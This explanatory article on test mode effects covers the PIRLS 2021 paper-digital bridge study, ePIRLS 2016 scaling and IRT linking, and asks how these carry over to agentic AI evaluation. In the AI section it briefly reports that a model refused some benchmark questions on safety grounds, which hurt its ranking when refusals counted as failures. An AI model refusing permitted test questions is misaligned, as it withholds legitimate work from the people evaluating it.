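# Mode effects in AI evaluation: do PIRLS-style paper-to-digital comparability studies carry over to agentic testing?

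## What a mode effect is, and what PIRLS and ePIRLS compared

A mode effect is a difference in test performance caused by how the test is taken, not by the ability it is meant to measure. *Mode* means how test-takers receive questions and give answers, such as on paper, on a screen, in a chat window, through software tools, or on a simulated website. Education researchers have compared paper tests with computer versions for about forty years. AI researchers ran into the problem later, when they turned to tool use and long tasks to measure abilities they had earlier measured by asking questions.

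Suppose one year's fourth-graders average 60% on a paper reading test, and the next year's average 54% on the same test on laptops. The averages alone don't show why the score fell. The second group may read less well, in which case an education ministry would want to worry about its schools. They may read just as well but find the questions harder on a laptop, say because they have to scroll back to the passage to check an answer. The ministry would then want to correct the scale. Or the laptop version may measure something slightly different, such as reading mixed with typing, in which case the ministry would want to stop comparing the two averages.

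In psychometrics, the study of how tests measure, the *construct* is the ability or tendency that the testers set out to measure, and an *item* is one scored question or task. A score can fall because the test takers changed, the items got harder, or the construct shifted.

Researchers define "mode effect" differently. Sweiry (2025), in *Making sense of mode effects*, a review for England's exam regulator Ofqual, quotes one definition that covers any difference due to the mode, another that covers only substantial differences, and a narrower one about whether questions written for paper become systematically easier or harder on a computer. The broad definition is the most useful here, because how much difference is "substantial" depends on how the score will be used. Sweiry also rightly criticizes most comparison studies for looking only at test totals, since a total can stay the same while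 some items get much harder and others much easier.

### PIRLS, digitalPIRLS and ePIRLS

The Progress in International Reading Literacy Study (PIRLS) tests reading comprehension in the fourth year of school. IEA, an international cooperative of research institutions and government agencies, has run it every five years since 2001. Children read stories and informational texts, then answer multiple-choice and written-response questions about them. IEA set the reporting scale in 2001 to have a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and every later round uses that scale. If a country's average falls from 520 to 510, its students' reading comprehension has fallen by a tenth of the 2001 standard deviation, provided that changes to the test did not affect the scores.

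In 2021, 26 of the 57 participating countries moved to a digital test, digitalPIRLS, and the other 31 stayed with paper booklets, according to IEA's *PIRLS 2021 International Results in Reading*. On screen, pupils could move freely through a text and open a panel with the questions. Part of the material came from the 2016 paper test, so IEA also gave these older questions on paper to a second random sample in the digital countries, about 1,500 pupils alongside a main sample of about 4,500. IEA could then compare the same questions in both modes with equivalent groups of pupils.

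ePIRLS is older and is a different kind of test. IEA launched it in 14 countries in 2016, while the main PIRLS test was still on paper. An animated teacher leads the child through several simulated websites to complete a school-like assignment in science or social studies, and the child has to find the information by way of tabs, links, navigation bars and scroll bars. People often take ePIRLS for "PIRLS on a computer", and the name invites the mistake. The computer version of PIRLS is digitalPIRLS. ePIRLS consists of new tasks, written for a setting that has no paper original. (The 2021 digital test then added to the confusion by including five ePIRLS tasks next to its 18 ordinary sets of texts and questions.)

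Nearly all the children who took ePIRLS in 2016 also took the paper test, and the organisers reported both results on the PIRLS scale, which has a centre point of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. They call the two sets of scores directly comparable, but only in a relative sense. If a country's ePIRLS score was higher than its PIRLS score, its students did relatively better online than on paper. This was true of some countries but not others. The organisers also describe the paper test as the more general measure of reading comprehension, so the two remain different tests despite the shared scale.

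Most of what follows about AI depends on this difference between moving the same items to a new mode and using new tasks in that mode. If equivalent groups answer identical questions on paper and on screen, any gap between their scores must come from the change of mode or from sampling chance. The gap can also come from differences in topic, length and difficulty when the tasks are new, and from skills the old test didn't require.

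Whether a score difference is a mode effect depends on what the testers say they are measuring, so more data will not settle the question. Suppose a child reads well but gets lost among browser tabs, and scores lower on ePIRLS than on paper. If the construct is reading comprehension, the lower score is a mode effect, because navigation gets in the way of showing comprehension. If the construct is online reading, finding the right page is part of the ability and the lower score is correct.

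*Dimensionality and Mode Effects in PIRLS 2016 and 2021* (Baghaei, Grammatikopoulou and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tests of linear reading on paper and nonlinear reading on a computer measure the same constructs. The 2016 tests make this hard to answer because all the linear texts were on paper and all the nonlinear ones were on a computer, so task type and mode changed together.

Even "the same item" is a matter of degree. Sweiry sorts the causes of mode effects into four stages of answering a question, and all four can differ while the wording stays identical:

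- how the information reaches the test taker, including its layout and amount;
- the thinking required, for example when a child on paper can scribble on the diagram and a child at a screen cannot;
- the response mechanism, such as handwriting against typing;
- how easily the test taker can go back and change an answer, which may alter the whole strategy.

### Separating the test taker from the item

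Percentages correct don't reliably show whether an item has become harder. A result of 60% might mean an easy item and a weak class, or a hard item and a strong one. *Item response theory* (IRT) is a family of models that separate item difficulty from test-taker ability. They calculate the chance of a correct answer from one number for the test taker and a few for the item.

For multiple-choice questions PIRLS uses the three-parameter logistic model. In the notation of the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *PIRLS 2016 Achievement Scaling Methodology*, with the subscripts left out, it reads:

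$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp\left(-1.7\,a\,(\theta-b)\right)}$$

Here θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, and *b* is the item's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The item's discrimination, *a*, is how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes *b*, so an item with a high *a* separates strong from weak readers sharply. The guessing floor, *c*, is the chance that a very weak reader picks the right option. It is zero for questions where the child writes an answer and the marker scores it right or wrong. The 1.7 is a conventional constant that only affects the units of *a*.

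Suppose an item has *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.2. For a pupil of ability 0, the exponent is zero, the fraction is 0.8/2 = 0.4, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.6. For a pupil of ability 1, exp(−1.7) is about 0.18, the fraction is 0.8/1.18, or 0.68, and the chance is 0.88. A pupil of ability −1 has a chance of 0.32. Real items look similar. For example, PIRLS (2023) published parameters for a multiple-choice item from the 2021 paper test with a discrimination of 1.026, a difficulty of −0.748 and a guessing floor of 0.185. A pupil whose ability equals that difficulty has a 59% chance of answering correctly.

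*PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology* (Bezirhan, Foy and von Davier, 2023) sets out the assumptions the model needs. One is that a single ability accounts for the answers. Reading stories and reading for information are similar enough to share a scale, but reading and gross motor skill would need separate ones. Reading and web navigation fall somewhere in between, which is the difficulty with ePIRLS. Another assumption is local independence, which means that once the ability is known, a right answer to one item doesn't help predict the answer to the next. This is reasonable for separate questions but not for the successive steps of a long computer task, where opening the wrong file at step three spoils step four. For such tests, it makes more sense to treat the whole task as one item.

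Ability and difficulty enter the formula only as the difference θ − *b*, so if every item were half a unit harder and every test taker half a unit abler, each predicted probability would stay the same. The Study Center's chapter calls this a linear indeterminacy, and the mean of 500 and standard deviation of 100 set in 2001 are a convention that resolves it. If the screen makes every item harder by the same amount, the answers look just like those of a weaker group on unchanged items. The two cases cannot be distinguished by fitting a model to those answers, which is why comparability studies need special designs.

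*Linking* means putting scores from two tests, or two modes, on one scale, and it always requires assuming that some part of the situation is the same on both sides. That part can be a set of items that have the same properties in both modes. It can also be the pupils, if the same pupils take both versions or if two groups drawn at random from one population take one version each, so that the groups differ in ability only by sampling error. Bezirhan and colleagues considered linking PIRLS 2021 through items but chose to link through pupils. Children in different countries had had very different amounts of practice with digital reading, including during the pandemic, so the team did not think it could assume that items had kept their properties on screen. It therefore allowed each item to have one set of parameters for paper and another for digital.

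### Measurement invariance

The property that the PIRLS team declined to assume is *measurement invariance*. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, give the standard definition, due to the psychometrician William Meredith. With θ again for the ability, it is

$$F(X \mid \theta, g) = F(X \mid \theta)$$

for every possible response, ability and group. *F* is the probability distribution of the responses *X*, and *g* is the group a test taker belongs to. In words: once the ability is known, the group adds nothing to a prediction of the answers. To study modes, let *g* stand for "took it on paper" or "took it on screen". Invariance does not require the groups to score the same. If one group reads better it will score higher, and the test can still be perfectly invariant. It only requires that two people *of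 equal ability* have the same chances.

An item can fail this condition in more than one way. The table shows two on-screen versions of the invented item from above. In one, the difficulty rises by half a unit. In the other, the difficulty is unchanged but the discrimination drops from 1 to 0.5.

| Ability | Paper | Screen, harder (*b* = 0.5) | Screen, less discriminating (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
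| −1 (weak) | 32% | 26% | 44% |
| 0 (average) | 60% | 44% | 60% |
| +1 (strong) | 88% | 76% | 76% |

The harder version is a uniform shift, because every reader loses the same half unit on the ability scale. The losses in percentage points differ because the curve is steeper in the middle. If all the items on a test shifted like this, one constant would correct the scores. The less discriminating version is a non-uniform shift, because strong readers lose 12 points, weak readers gain 12, and average readers score the same. No single constant can correct this, since any constant that helps the strong readers increases the error for the weak ones. In a class with equal numbers of the three kinds of reader, the average is 60% both on paper and on screen, so a study that compared only the averages would report that the mode made no difference.

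Psychometricians therefore also use weaker forms of invariance. In the simple linear model that Sühr and colleagues use, each item score is an intercept plus a loading times the trait plus noise. *Metric invariance* requires only that the loadings be equal; the intercepts and noise can differ. Roughly, an item can still meet this requirement if it has only become harder, but not if it has become worse at separating strong test-takers from weak ones.

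Sühr and colleagues object to giving language models human intelligence and personality tests and interpreting the results as if a human had taken them, because the measurement model behind such a test was fitted to people. Their argument concerns a change of test taker, not of mode, but it also applies to PIRLS, where an item's difficulty is its difficulty for ten-year-olds. A study of mode effects in AI models can copy the design of the school studies, but it has to estimate its item parameters from AI models.

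### Modes in AI evaluation

Traditional AI benchmarks use a *static question format*, in which the model gets a fixed prompt and answers once, with no environment to act on. This chat mode is the closest equivalent to a paper test. In an *agentic evaluation*, the model takes a series of actions, sees the results, and is scored on what it did or achieved. The actions may be calls to tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, or clicks and form entries on a simulated website, which makes the format quite similar to ePIRLS. Sweiry's stages have clear counterparts in AI testing. An agent may have to fetch a text page by page instead of getting it all in the prompt, and it can often run its code, see the error and try again, whereas a chat answer is final.

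AI tests use a *harness*, or scaffold, which school tests mostly lack. It is the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and limits during a test. Two laboratories can test the same model on the same items with different harnesses. The article *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, refused some test questions on safety grounds. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when testers let another model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer the refused questions, but its standing dropped significantly when they scored refusals as failures, even though its ability had not changed.

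New benchmarks for language models are increasingly interactive. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) mapped 14,767 papers from January 2022 to August 2026 that introduced or substantially updated a benchmark. Between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2026, the share with an interactive set-up, where the model gets feedback that depends on its actions, rose from 9.5% to 28.2%. The share that tested agents or tool-using systems rose from 9.0% to 28.3%. A language model assigned these labels from the full texts. Wang manually checked whether 100 papers belonged in the collection, but that check did not cover the design labels. The rise would remain if 5% of the labels were wrong in each period. Because the figures count proposed benchmarks, they provide little evidence about which ones people use.

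Over the same period, the share of papers with a fixed collection of items, tasks or starting states hardly moved, from 95.7% to 95.0%. So interaction has mostly been added to fixed task sets rather than replacing them. Wang gives the example of Asuka-Bench, which has 50 fixed web-development tasks but lets the agent revise its work after feedback from a browser. This is fairly good for comparability, because running the same items twice requires at least a fixed set of tasks. But scoring has also been changing. Scoring by execution or by the state of the environment rose from 16.9% to 28.4% of papers, while scoring against reference answers or by fixed metrics fell from 72.6% to 59.6%. When a capability moves from a question benchmark to an agentic one, the mode, the tasks and the scoring may well all change together.

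A difference between two tests can easily be mistaken for a mode effect, as a result from the research organisation Epoch AI shows. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, including the two models at the top of its general capabilities index. The index ranks models against each other, while the employee standard is about whether a model's work is good enough for a job. A model can therefore top the index and fail the employee standard whatever the mode, so the result doesn't show that moving from benchmarks to real work made the models perform worse.

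That is useful to anyone choosing a model, but it does not show a mode effect. To find one, a study would have to give one model the same questions in two modes, for instance as plain prompts and as documents it must find and open on a simulated website, while keeping the tools, effort setting and scoring the same.

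## Equivalent groups of pupils: the PIRLS 2021 paper and digital comparison

PIRLS 2021 came close to this design, but with two matched groups of pupils instead of a single test taker. In each country that tested digitally, a second sample, called the *bridge sample*, took the test on paper. Its main purpose was to keep the digital scores comparable with those of earlier rounds. Measuring the mode effect in each country was a secondary purpose, and the bridge samples are rather small for that.

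### How the comparison worked

Eight of the 18 texts in the 2021 test had already appeared in the 2016 paper test. The designers made the digital versions look as much like the paper pages as they could, and included a highlighter so that pupils could mark the text as they would with a pencil. For the bridge samples, countries printed the paper originals in eight booklets. Yin, Bezirhan and colleagues report in *Implementing the PIRLS 2021 Achievement Scaling Methodology* that seven of these repeated booklets from 2016 and the eighth paired two old texts in a new way. The booklets contained 117 questions, all also in the digital test, of which 57 were multiple choice and 60 required a written answer. Johansone explains in *Survey Operations Procedures for PIRLS 2021* that countries had to reuse their 2016 translations of the old texts.

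The target for the bridge sample was 1,500 pupils per country, but actual numbers ranged from 835 in Malta to 3,207 in Kazakhstan. Countries sampled whole classes. In Singapore, every bridge pupil attended a school that also ran the digital test, so one class might work on paper while another worked on computers. In Finland, Italy and Sweden, the two samples came from entirely separate schools. Pupils had 40 minutes for each half of the test. The software logged them out of the digital test when time was up, while an adult enforced the limit for the paper test.

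Psychometricians call two such samples *randomly equivalent groups*. One advantage is that no child sits the test twice, so nobody does better just from having already seen the questions.

The comparison depends on the samples being equivalent. Yin, Fishbein and colleagues checked this in *Examining Country-Level Differences Between digitalPIRLS Data and Bridge Data* by comparing the samples' exclusion and participation rates and the pupils' age, sex, home language and socioeconomic status. The samples generally matched well, though Malta, with its small paper (bridge) sample, was an outlier on home language, and Croatia was a marginal one on the share of poorer homes. A few sampling figures also differed more than is ideal. Kazakhstan excluded 3.9% of pupils from the digital sample and 8.5% from the paper one, and in Flemish Belgium 80% of the schools first chosen for the digital test took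 part, against 93% for paper. These differences in single countries could hardly create a difference across all of them.

Nobody could check whether the groups matched on reading ability, the most important characteristic, because each group took the test in only one mode. The comparison therefore depends on random sampling to have made the groups similar in ability.

### Lower scores on screen

In the 18 countries that tested at the normal time, the end of fourth grade, pupils answered 66.76% of the common questions correctly on paper and 60.56% on screen, a difference of 6.20 percentage points. The standard errors of the two averages are 0.20 and 0.16, so sampling error cannot plausibly explain the difference. Scores were lower on screen in all 18 countries. The gap was smallest in Finland, where pupils scored 69.21% on paper and 65.00% on screen, and largest in Portugal.

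*Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, a much larger American study, also found that scores were generally lower on screen. It used data on about 930,000 students from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, the main US national school test, which had randomly assigned students to paper or screen. The largest effect was in fourth-grade reading, the subject and age group that PIRLS tests.

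Seven more countries in the PIRLS comparison postponed testing because of the pandemic and tested the same cohort at the start of fifth grade. Their average fell by less, from 59.95% on paper to 54.97% on screen. PIRLS's *Countries’ Reading Achievement* reports that pupils averaged 10.8 years old across all 14 countries that tested late in this way, including those that stayed on paper, and 10.2 in the countries that tested on time.

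The age difference makes it hard to compare the late countries with the others, though it does not bias the comparison within a late country, where the paper and digital pupils were the same age. Older children may be more at ease with scrolling and typing, and the American study found larger mode effects in lower grades. A smaller fall in the late countries could therefore be due to age or to something else about those countries. PIRLS cannot separate these explanations because it has no scores for the same children at the end of fourth grade. The organisers left the late countries out when they linked the two modes.

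Most of the difference between the late countries and the others comes from Saudi Arabia, the only country where scores didn't fall on screen. Pupils there scored 41.55% on paper and 41.71% on screen. Scores in the other six late countries fell by 5.8 points on average, close to the 6.2 points in the countries that tested on time. So age probably mattered less than it appears from the raw averages. The Saudi result remains unexplained. Pupils guessing in both modes because the test was too hard doesn't seem to explain it, since Qatar and the United Arab Emirates also had low averages, and their scores fell by 7.8 and 5.5 points.

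The United States is the 26th digital country. It also tested late and ran both modes, and it chose to report its paper scores as its official result.

### Portugal in the formula

The fall of 6.20 points is an average, and a country can lose more or less than that. To find out how much, Yin and colleagues used a version of *difference in differences*, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in a reference group. Let $P_k$ and $D_k$ be country *k*'s percentages correct on paper and on the digital test, and let $\bar P$ and $\bar D$ be the averages of the 18 countries. The country's own mode difference is then

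$$\Delta_k = (D_k - \bar D) - (P_k - \bar P)$$

Portugal scored 66.19% on paper, 0.57 points below the average, and 57.06% on screen, 3.50 points below the average. Its score fell by 9.13 points from paper to screen, while the average fell by 6.20, so Portugal lost 2.93 points more than average.

The uncertainty takes a little more work. For each mode, the squared standard error of a country's distance from the average is

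$$S_d^2 = S_I^2 + \frac{N-2}{N}\,S_k^2$$

where $S_k$ is the standard error of the country's score, $S_I$ is the standard error of the international average, and *N* is the number of countries in that average. The fraction is there because Portugal is itself one of the 18, so its own sampling error moves the average a little in the same direction. Portugal's standard errors were 0.78 on paper and 0.59 on screen. With *N* = 18, the formula gives 0.76 for paper and 0.58 for screen, and combining the two (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives 0.96.

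The extra loss is about three times its standard error, which would be unusual if Portugal were an average country. The true uncertainty may be a bit smaller, because the calculation treats the two samples as independent even though 88% of Portugal's bridge pupils were in schools that also gave the digital test. Yin and colleagues note that this overlap can make the standard error too large.

In five of the 25 countries, the fall in scores differed from the average by more than chance would normally allow. Scores fell more in Portugal, Chinese Taipei and Israel, and less in Lithuania and Saudi Arabia, which both tested late. With 25 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would cross it by chance, so some of the five differences are probably real.

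### Why PIRLS gave up on linking through items

The organisers still had to put the digital scores on the old scale. One way is *item-based linking*. The analyst looks for a large set of questions that work the same way in both modes, or that have all become harder by the same amount, and uses them as fixed points for measuring the pupils. The two groups of pupils need not be equivalent. But if the difficulty of these questions has changed in a way the analyst missed, the error carries over into the pupils' scores.

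TIMSS, IEA's sister study in mathematics and science, used this approach when it went digital in 2019, after an item equivalence experiment. It worked well there. The questions had shifted only slightly, by the equivalent of about 5 to 10 points on the TIMSS scale.

The PIRLS team had doubts from the start because children had uneven practice with screens, and the data supported those doubts. Yin and colleagues estimated each question's parameters separately for paper and for screen. The table shows the correlations between the two sets of estimates, alongside those from the fourth-grade TIMSS tests.

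| Item parameter | PIRLS 2021 reading | TIMSS 2019 mathematics | TIMSS 2019 science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Guessing | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The correlation of 0.88 between paper and digital difficulty is a bad sign here, even though it looks high. If the screen had made every question harder by the same amount, however large, the correlation would have been 1. A lower correlation means that some questions shifted much more than others, or that the estimates are noisy, which is a particular problem for the guessing parameter. Squaring the correlations shows that paper difficulty accounts for about 90% of the variation in digital difficulty in TIMSS, but only about 77% in PIRLS.

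Most of the reading questions were harder on screen, but some were about the same or easier. Some also changed in discrimination, so their shifts were non-uniform. Very few questions behaved alike in both modes, too few to anchor an item-based link.

The biggest shifts in difficulty were in questions from PIRLS Literacy, an easier version of the test from 2016. Its paper booklets split each text into short portions and printed the questions about each portion on the facing page. The digital test used one layout for everything, so these questions were no longer beside the relevant lines and children had to find the lines first. This plausibly explains the shift. However, the Literacy questions were already easier than the rest, and Yin and colleagues think the switch to digital may have affected easy questions more. The data do not show whether layout or easiness mattered more.

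The bridge booklets did not include these Literacy texts, so none of the 117 common questions came from them, and the lost layout cannot explain any of the 6.20-point fall. No equivalent groups answered the Literacy questions in both modes, so the evidence about them is weaker than the evidence about the 117. The paper estimates for the Literacy questions, and for the questions that were new in 2021, come from pupils in countries that stayed on paper. Some of the scatter between paper and digital parameters may therefore reflect differences between countries.

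Moving a test to screens does not always affect some questions more than others. In the American data, the mode effect was largely consistent across questions, even though the average loss was greatest in fourth-grade reading. The PIRLS interface, with its long texts and separate question panel, may have affected some questions more than others, but this is a guess.

### Linking through the pupils

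PIRLS instead used *population-based linking*, which treats the two groups of pupils as equivalent. The analyst adjusts the digital scale until both groups have the same distribution of reading ability, and individual questions can change in any way. According to Bezirhan and colleagues, the first PIRLS, in 2001, used the same method to link a color booklet to black-and-white ones.

According to Yin and colleagues' scaling chapter, the analysts began with only the paper data. They combined the 2016 data with the 2021 paper data, including the bridge samples, and estimated the properties of all the paper questions together. This put the bridge pupils on the existing PIRLS scale.

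They then added 61,256 pupils who took the digital test, from 16 countries that had tested on time and had also taken part in 2016. They estimated 601 sets of question parameters, 329 for paper and 272 for screen. They linked the two modes by modeling each country's bridge and digital samples with a single ability distribution.

The last step was to convert the digital results to the reporting scale. If θ is a pupil's ability as estimated from the digital test, the reported score is

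$$\text{score} = A + B\theta, \qquad B = \frac{\sigma_{\text{bridge}}}{\sigma_{\text{digital}}}, \qquad A = \mu_{\text{bridge}} - B\,\mu_{\text{digital}}$$

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each group's estimates across the 16 countries. PIRLS does this five times, because it represents each pupil's ability by five *plausible values*, random draws from the range of abilities that fit the pupil's answers and background. In the first of the five sets, the bridge pupils had a mean of 537.9 and a standard deviation of 76.7 on the PIRLS scale. The digital pupils had a mean of almost exactly zero and a standard deviation of 0.761 on the model's own scale. So *B* is 76.7 divided by 0.761, or about 100.7, and *A* is about 538.1. A digital pupil with an estimated ability of 0.5 gets a score of about 588.

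After the link, the 18 countries that tested on time averaged 533 on both paper and screen. The link sets these averages equal, so the match doesn't show that the mode made no difference. The averages would still have matched if pupils had lost 20 percentage points on screen. The average mode effect has to be measured before the link, when it was 6.20 points in favor of paper.

A loss of 6.20 percentage points comes to about 30 points on the PIRLS scale. Singapore's bridge pupils scored 75.60% and averaged 582 on the scale, while Flemish Belgium's scored 59.14% and averaged 503, so one percentage point corresponds to roughly five scale points. This conversion is only rough because the relation between the two is not linear. Still, it suggests that without the correction, a typical digital country would have seemed to lose nearly a third of the original standard deviation even if its children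 read as well as before.

Matching distributions also doesn't show whether the two tests measure the same construct. With equivalent groups, one could convert children's running speeds to a mean of 533 and report them on the reading scale. The PIRLS link is meaningful because both versions are designed to measure the same kind of reading and share many texts and questions.

### The country differences that remain

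The link corrects every digital country by the same rule, so a country where the screen mattered more than average still has a gap between its paper and digital scores. Yin and colleagues calculated this gap twice, first with digital scores based only on the common questions, then with the final digital scores, which also draw on the newer texts and the ePIRLS web tasks. The table shows both gaps beside the percentage-point measure used above for Portugal. A minus sign means pupils did worse on screen than the average correction predicts. Standard errors are in brackets.

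| Country | Percentage points | Scale points, common questions | Scale points, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Taipei | −2.58 (0.82) | −14 (3.8) | −16 (3.9) |
| Portugal | −2.93 (0.96) | −11 (4.4) | −11 (4.1) |
| Italy | −1.59 (0.88) | −10 (4.0) | −8 (4.0) |
| Israel | −2.53 (1.02) | −3 (4.9) | +1 (4.7) |
| Norway | +1.30 (0.98) | +8 (4.4) | +16 (4.1) |
| Lithuania (late) | +2.96 (1.14) | +11 (5.0) | +10 (4.8) |
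| Saudi Arabia (late) | +6.36 (1.69) | +34 (9.5) | +31 (9.3) |

Chinese Taipei, Portugal, Lithuania and Saudi Arabia stand out on all three measures. Israel stands out only in percentage points, and Italy only in scale points on the common questions. Norway's gap doubles when the other questions are included, so half of the larger gap seems to come from what the digital test added rather than from moving the old questions to a screen. Yin and colleagues advise reading the country results as "tendencies rather than definitive indicators", because each bridge sample was about a third the size of the digital one. That seems right for Israel and Italy, but perhaps too cautious for Chinese Taipei, whose gap is about four times its standard error.

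Whether a country reports a rise or a fall in reading can depend on whether its pupils are tested on paper or on screen. Portugal averaged 528 on paper in 2016. In 2021 its pupils averaged 520 on screen and 531 on paper, a gap of 11 points, and IAVE (2023), the country's institute for educational assessment, reported a fall on the digital test and a rise on the paper one. The three-point rise is smaller than the bridge sample's standard error of 3.4, so Portuguese reading may well not have changed at all. But the paper result does not support the eight-point decline in the digital trend.

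An average correction can be right for the digital countries as a group but still wrong for any one of them, as differences like Portugal's show. The American study is more reassuring about groups within a country. After correcting for the overall mode effect, it found that the remaining differences by sex, ethnicity, disability, language status and family background were small and mostly not significant.

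### What the design cannot separate

Random assignment shows that something about the digital test lowered scores, but it does not show what. Yin and colleagues list several possible causes, all of which changed at once in the digital group: reading on a screen, different test-taking strategies, finding information in the text, typing the answers, technical trouble, and how engaged the children were.

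Of the 27 national coordinators who answered a question about the digital test software, 12 reported problems, such as trouble logging in or a system that froze or crashed, according to Johansone. Nine said that most schools did not have enough devices to test a whole class at once, so some schools had to run several sessions. Test administrators also found that some children did not know how to scroll. Under a broad definition, all of these problems are part of the mode effect, since a child whose laptop freezes scores lower because of how the test is delivered. But better equipment would fix crashes, while difficulty reading long texts on a screen might persist. The 6.20 points reflect the combined effect of the texts, software, laptops and classroom conditions in 2021, and would not necessarily apply to another digital reading test.

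The Portuguese news site Sul Informação reported that the head of IAVE suspected the question box, which opened on top of the long texts and covered part of them. This could well have lowered pupils' scores. But digital pupils in other countries used the same software, so the box explains the average fall better than it explains Portugal's extra 2.93 points.

The existing data could help a little in explaining why scores fell. If typing caused much of the drop, scores should have fallen more on the 60 written questions than on the 57 multiple-choice ones. That pattern would be only a hint, because written questions also tend to require a different kind of thinking. A proper test would change one thing at a time, for example by having some pupils read on screen but write their answers on paper.

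Both samples in a country lived through the same pandemic school closures, so the closures alone cannot have produced a gap between paper and screen. They may have changed its size, though, if months of online lessons made some children better at reading on a screen. The 6.20-point gap therefore describes the children of 2021, and a later cohort might lose more or less. Bezirhan and colleagues also acknowledge that the link does not remove the effects of late testing.

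All countries take PIRLS 2026 digitally, and those switching in this round can choose whether to run a comparison with paper. A country that doesn't run one will have no direct measure of how much its own pupils lose or gain on a screen, and Portugal's 11 points show that an international average can be a poor substitute.

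## The same pupils on different tasks: ePIRLS and online reading

ePIRLS 2016 reversed the design of the 2021 bridge study, which gave the same questions to different pupils. In 2016, the same pupils took both a paper test and a web test, but the two tests had no questions in common. This design shows precisely which countries do relatively better online. It cannot show whether children in general read better or worse online than on paper, although the published scores look as if they could.

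### What the pupils did

Foy and Yin, in *Scaling the PIRLS 2016 Achievement Data*, count 73,597 pupils in 14 countries who took both tests, about 82% of the PIRLS pupils in those countries. The analysts removed another 1,740 who had taken only ePIRLS. Most of the gaps in coverage were in a few countries. Some Canadian provinces did not take part, and Ireland tested random subsamples because many of its schools had too few computers. Some schools in Denmark, Norway and Sweden dropped out, generally because they had no compatible computers, so the results for those countries mainly describe better-equipped schools. The comparison between the two tests is still fair, because the organizers compared each country's ePIRLS average with the same pupils' paper scores.

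*Assessment Design for PIRLS, PIRLS Literacy, and ePIRLS in 2016*, by Martin, Mullis and Foy, describes a plan for four web tasks, with room for more. The final test had five. Each pupil did two tasks, for 40 minutes each, and software chose them at random from the 20 possible ordered pairs. This meant that no task systematically went to stronger readers or always came last, when children are tired.

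Eivers and Delaney (2018) state in *PIRLS and ePIRLS 2016* that the tests do not overlap in content. Half of the paper test is about stories, while ePIRLS has only informational material. On ePIRLS, 55 of the 91 questions (60%) require a written answer, which children have to type, compared with 89 of the 175 paper questions (51%). A slow typist could therefore score lower on ePIRLS without having any trouble with websites.

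### Why the average difference is close to zero

Foy and Yin had to place 91 new questions on a scale defined by other questions. They analyzed the pupils' answers to both tests together. For the paper questions, they kept the difficulty, discrimination and guessing values from the main study. For the ePIRLS questions, they estimated the values that fitted best. Because the paper questions placed the pupils on the existing scale, the same pupils' answers to the ePIRLS questions could be used to place those questions on it too. Finally, they converted the ePIRLS results to reported scores with the same constants as for the paper results. In the first of the five sets of plausible values, a pupil of ability θ gets a score of 516.97 + 96.60θ.

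Suppose that websites lower every child's effective reading ability by an amount *m*. The model would predict the same answers if every web question were harder by *m* instead, because it uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. The paper questions fix ability (θ), while the difficulties of the web questions are estimated freely, so the analysis attributes the whole loss to difficulty. It then adjusts the pupils' scores for that difficulty, so the scores don't show the loss.

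Differences between countries do not disappear in the same way, because each question has one difficulty for all 14 countries. If $m_c$ is the loss in country *c* and $\bar m$ is the average loss, then the country's reported difference between ePIRLS and PIRLS is roughly

$$\bar m - m_c$$

Suppose the average loss is 30 points. A country that loses 45 points will have an ePIRLS score 15 points below its paper score, and a country that loses 15 will have one 15 points above. The second country's pupils read worse online, but the published table shows them doing better. The differences across countries add up to about zero however large the average loss is.

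This conclusion is an inference from the steps Foy and Yin describe, not one they draw themselves. It assumes that the countries had similar weight in the analysis, as they do in the main PIRLS scaling. The published results fit it well. The 14 countries average 539 on both ePIRLS and the whole paper test, and the mean of the 14 differences is about +0.1. The mean difference is about −0.4 when ePIRLS is compared with only the informational half of the paper test. The comparison with the whole test is the better check because Foy and Yin linked ePIRLS to the overall reading scale. A mean near zero would be weak evidence if we didn't know the scaling method, since it would also appear if children really did read equally well in both settings.

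The TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *ePIRLS 2016 International Results in Online Informational Reading* reports that across countries "there was not a predominant pattern one way or the other". But the scaling would have balanced the published PIRLS and ePIRLS scores on average even if children everywhere had struggled badly with the websites. Fitting new simulated-web tasks for AI models to ability scores from an older question-answering test would likewise hide any general difficulty with the web tasks.

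### Country differences

The table compares each country's ePIRLS average with its paper results. A plus sign means its pupils did relatively better on ePIRLS.

| Country | ePIRLS score | Difference from paper informational reading | Difference from whole paper test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 558 | +15 | +11 |
| United States | 557 | +13 | +7 |
| Singapore | 588 | +9 | +12 |
| Norway (fifth grade) | 568 | +8 | +8 |
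| United Arab Emirates | 468 | +8 | +18 |
| Israel | 536 | +6 | +5 |
| Sweden | 559 | +5 | +4 |
| Ireland | 567 | +3 | +1 |
| Canada | 543 | +3 | 0 |
| Portugal | 522 | −6 | −5 |
| Georgia | 477 | −10 | −12 |
| Italy | 532 | −17 | −16 |
| Slovenia | 525 | −19 | −18 |
| Chinese Taipei | 546 | −24 | −13 |

The standard errors of these differences are only 0.8 to 2.4 points. Testing the same children twice makes the comparison more precise, because a sample that happens to include many strong readers raises both averages. In Chinese Taipei, the standard errors of the ePIRLS and paper informational averages were 2.0 and 2.2 points. The standard error of the difference was 1.5 points, compared with about 3.0 if the two averages had come from separate samples.

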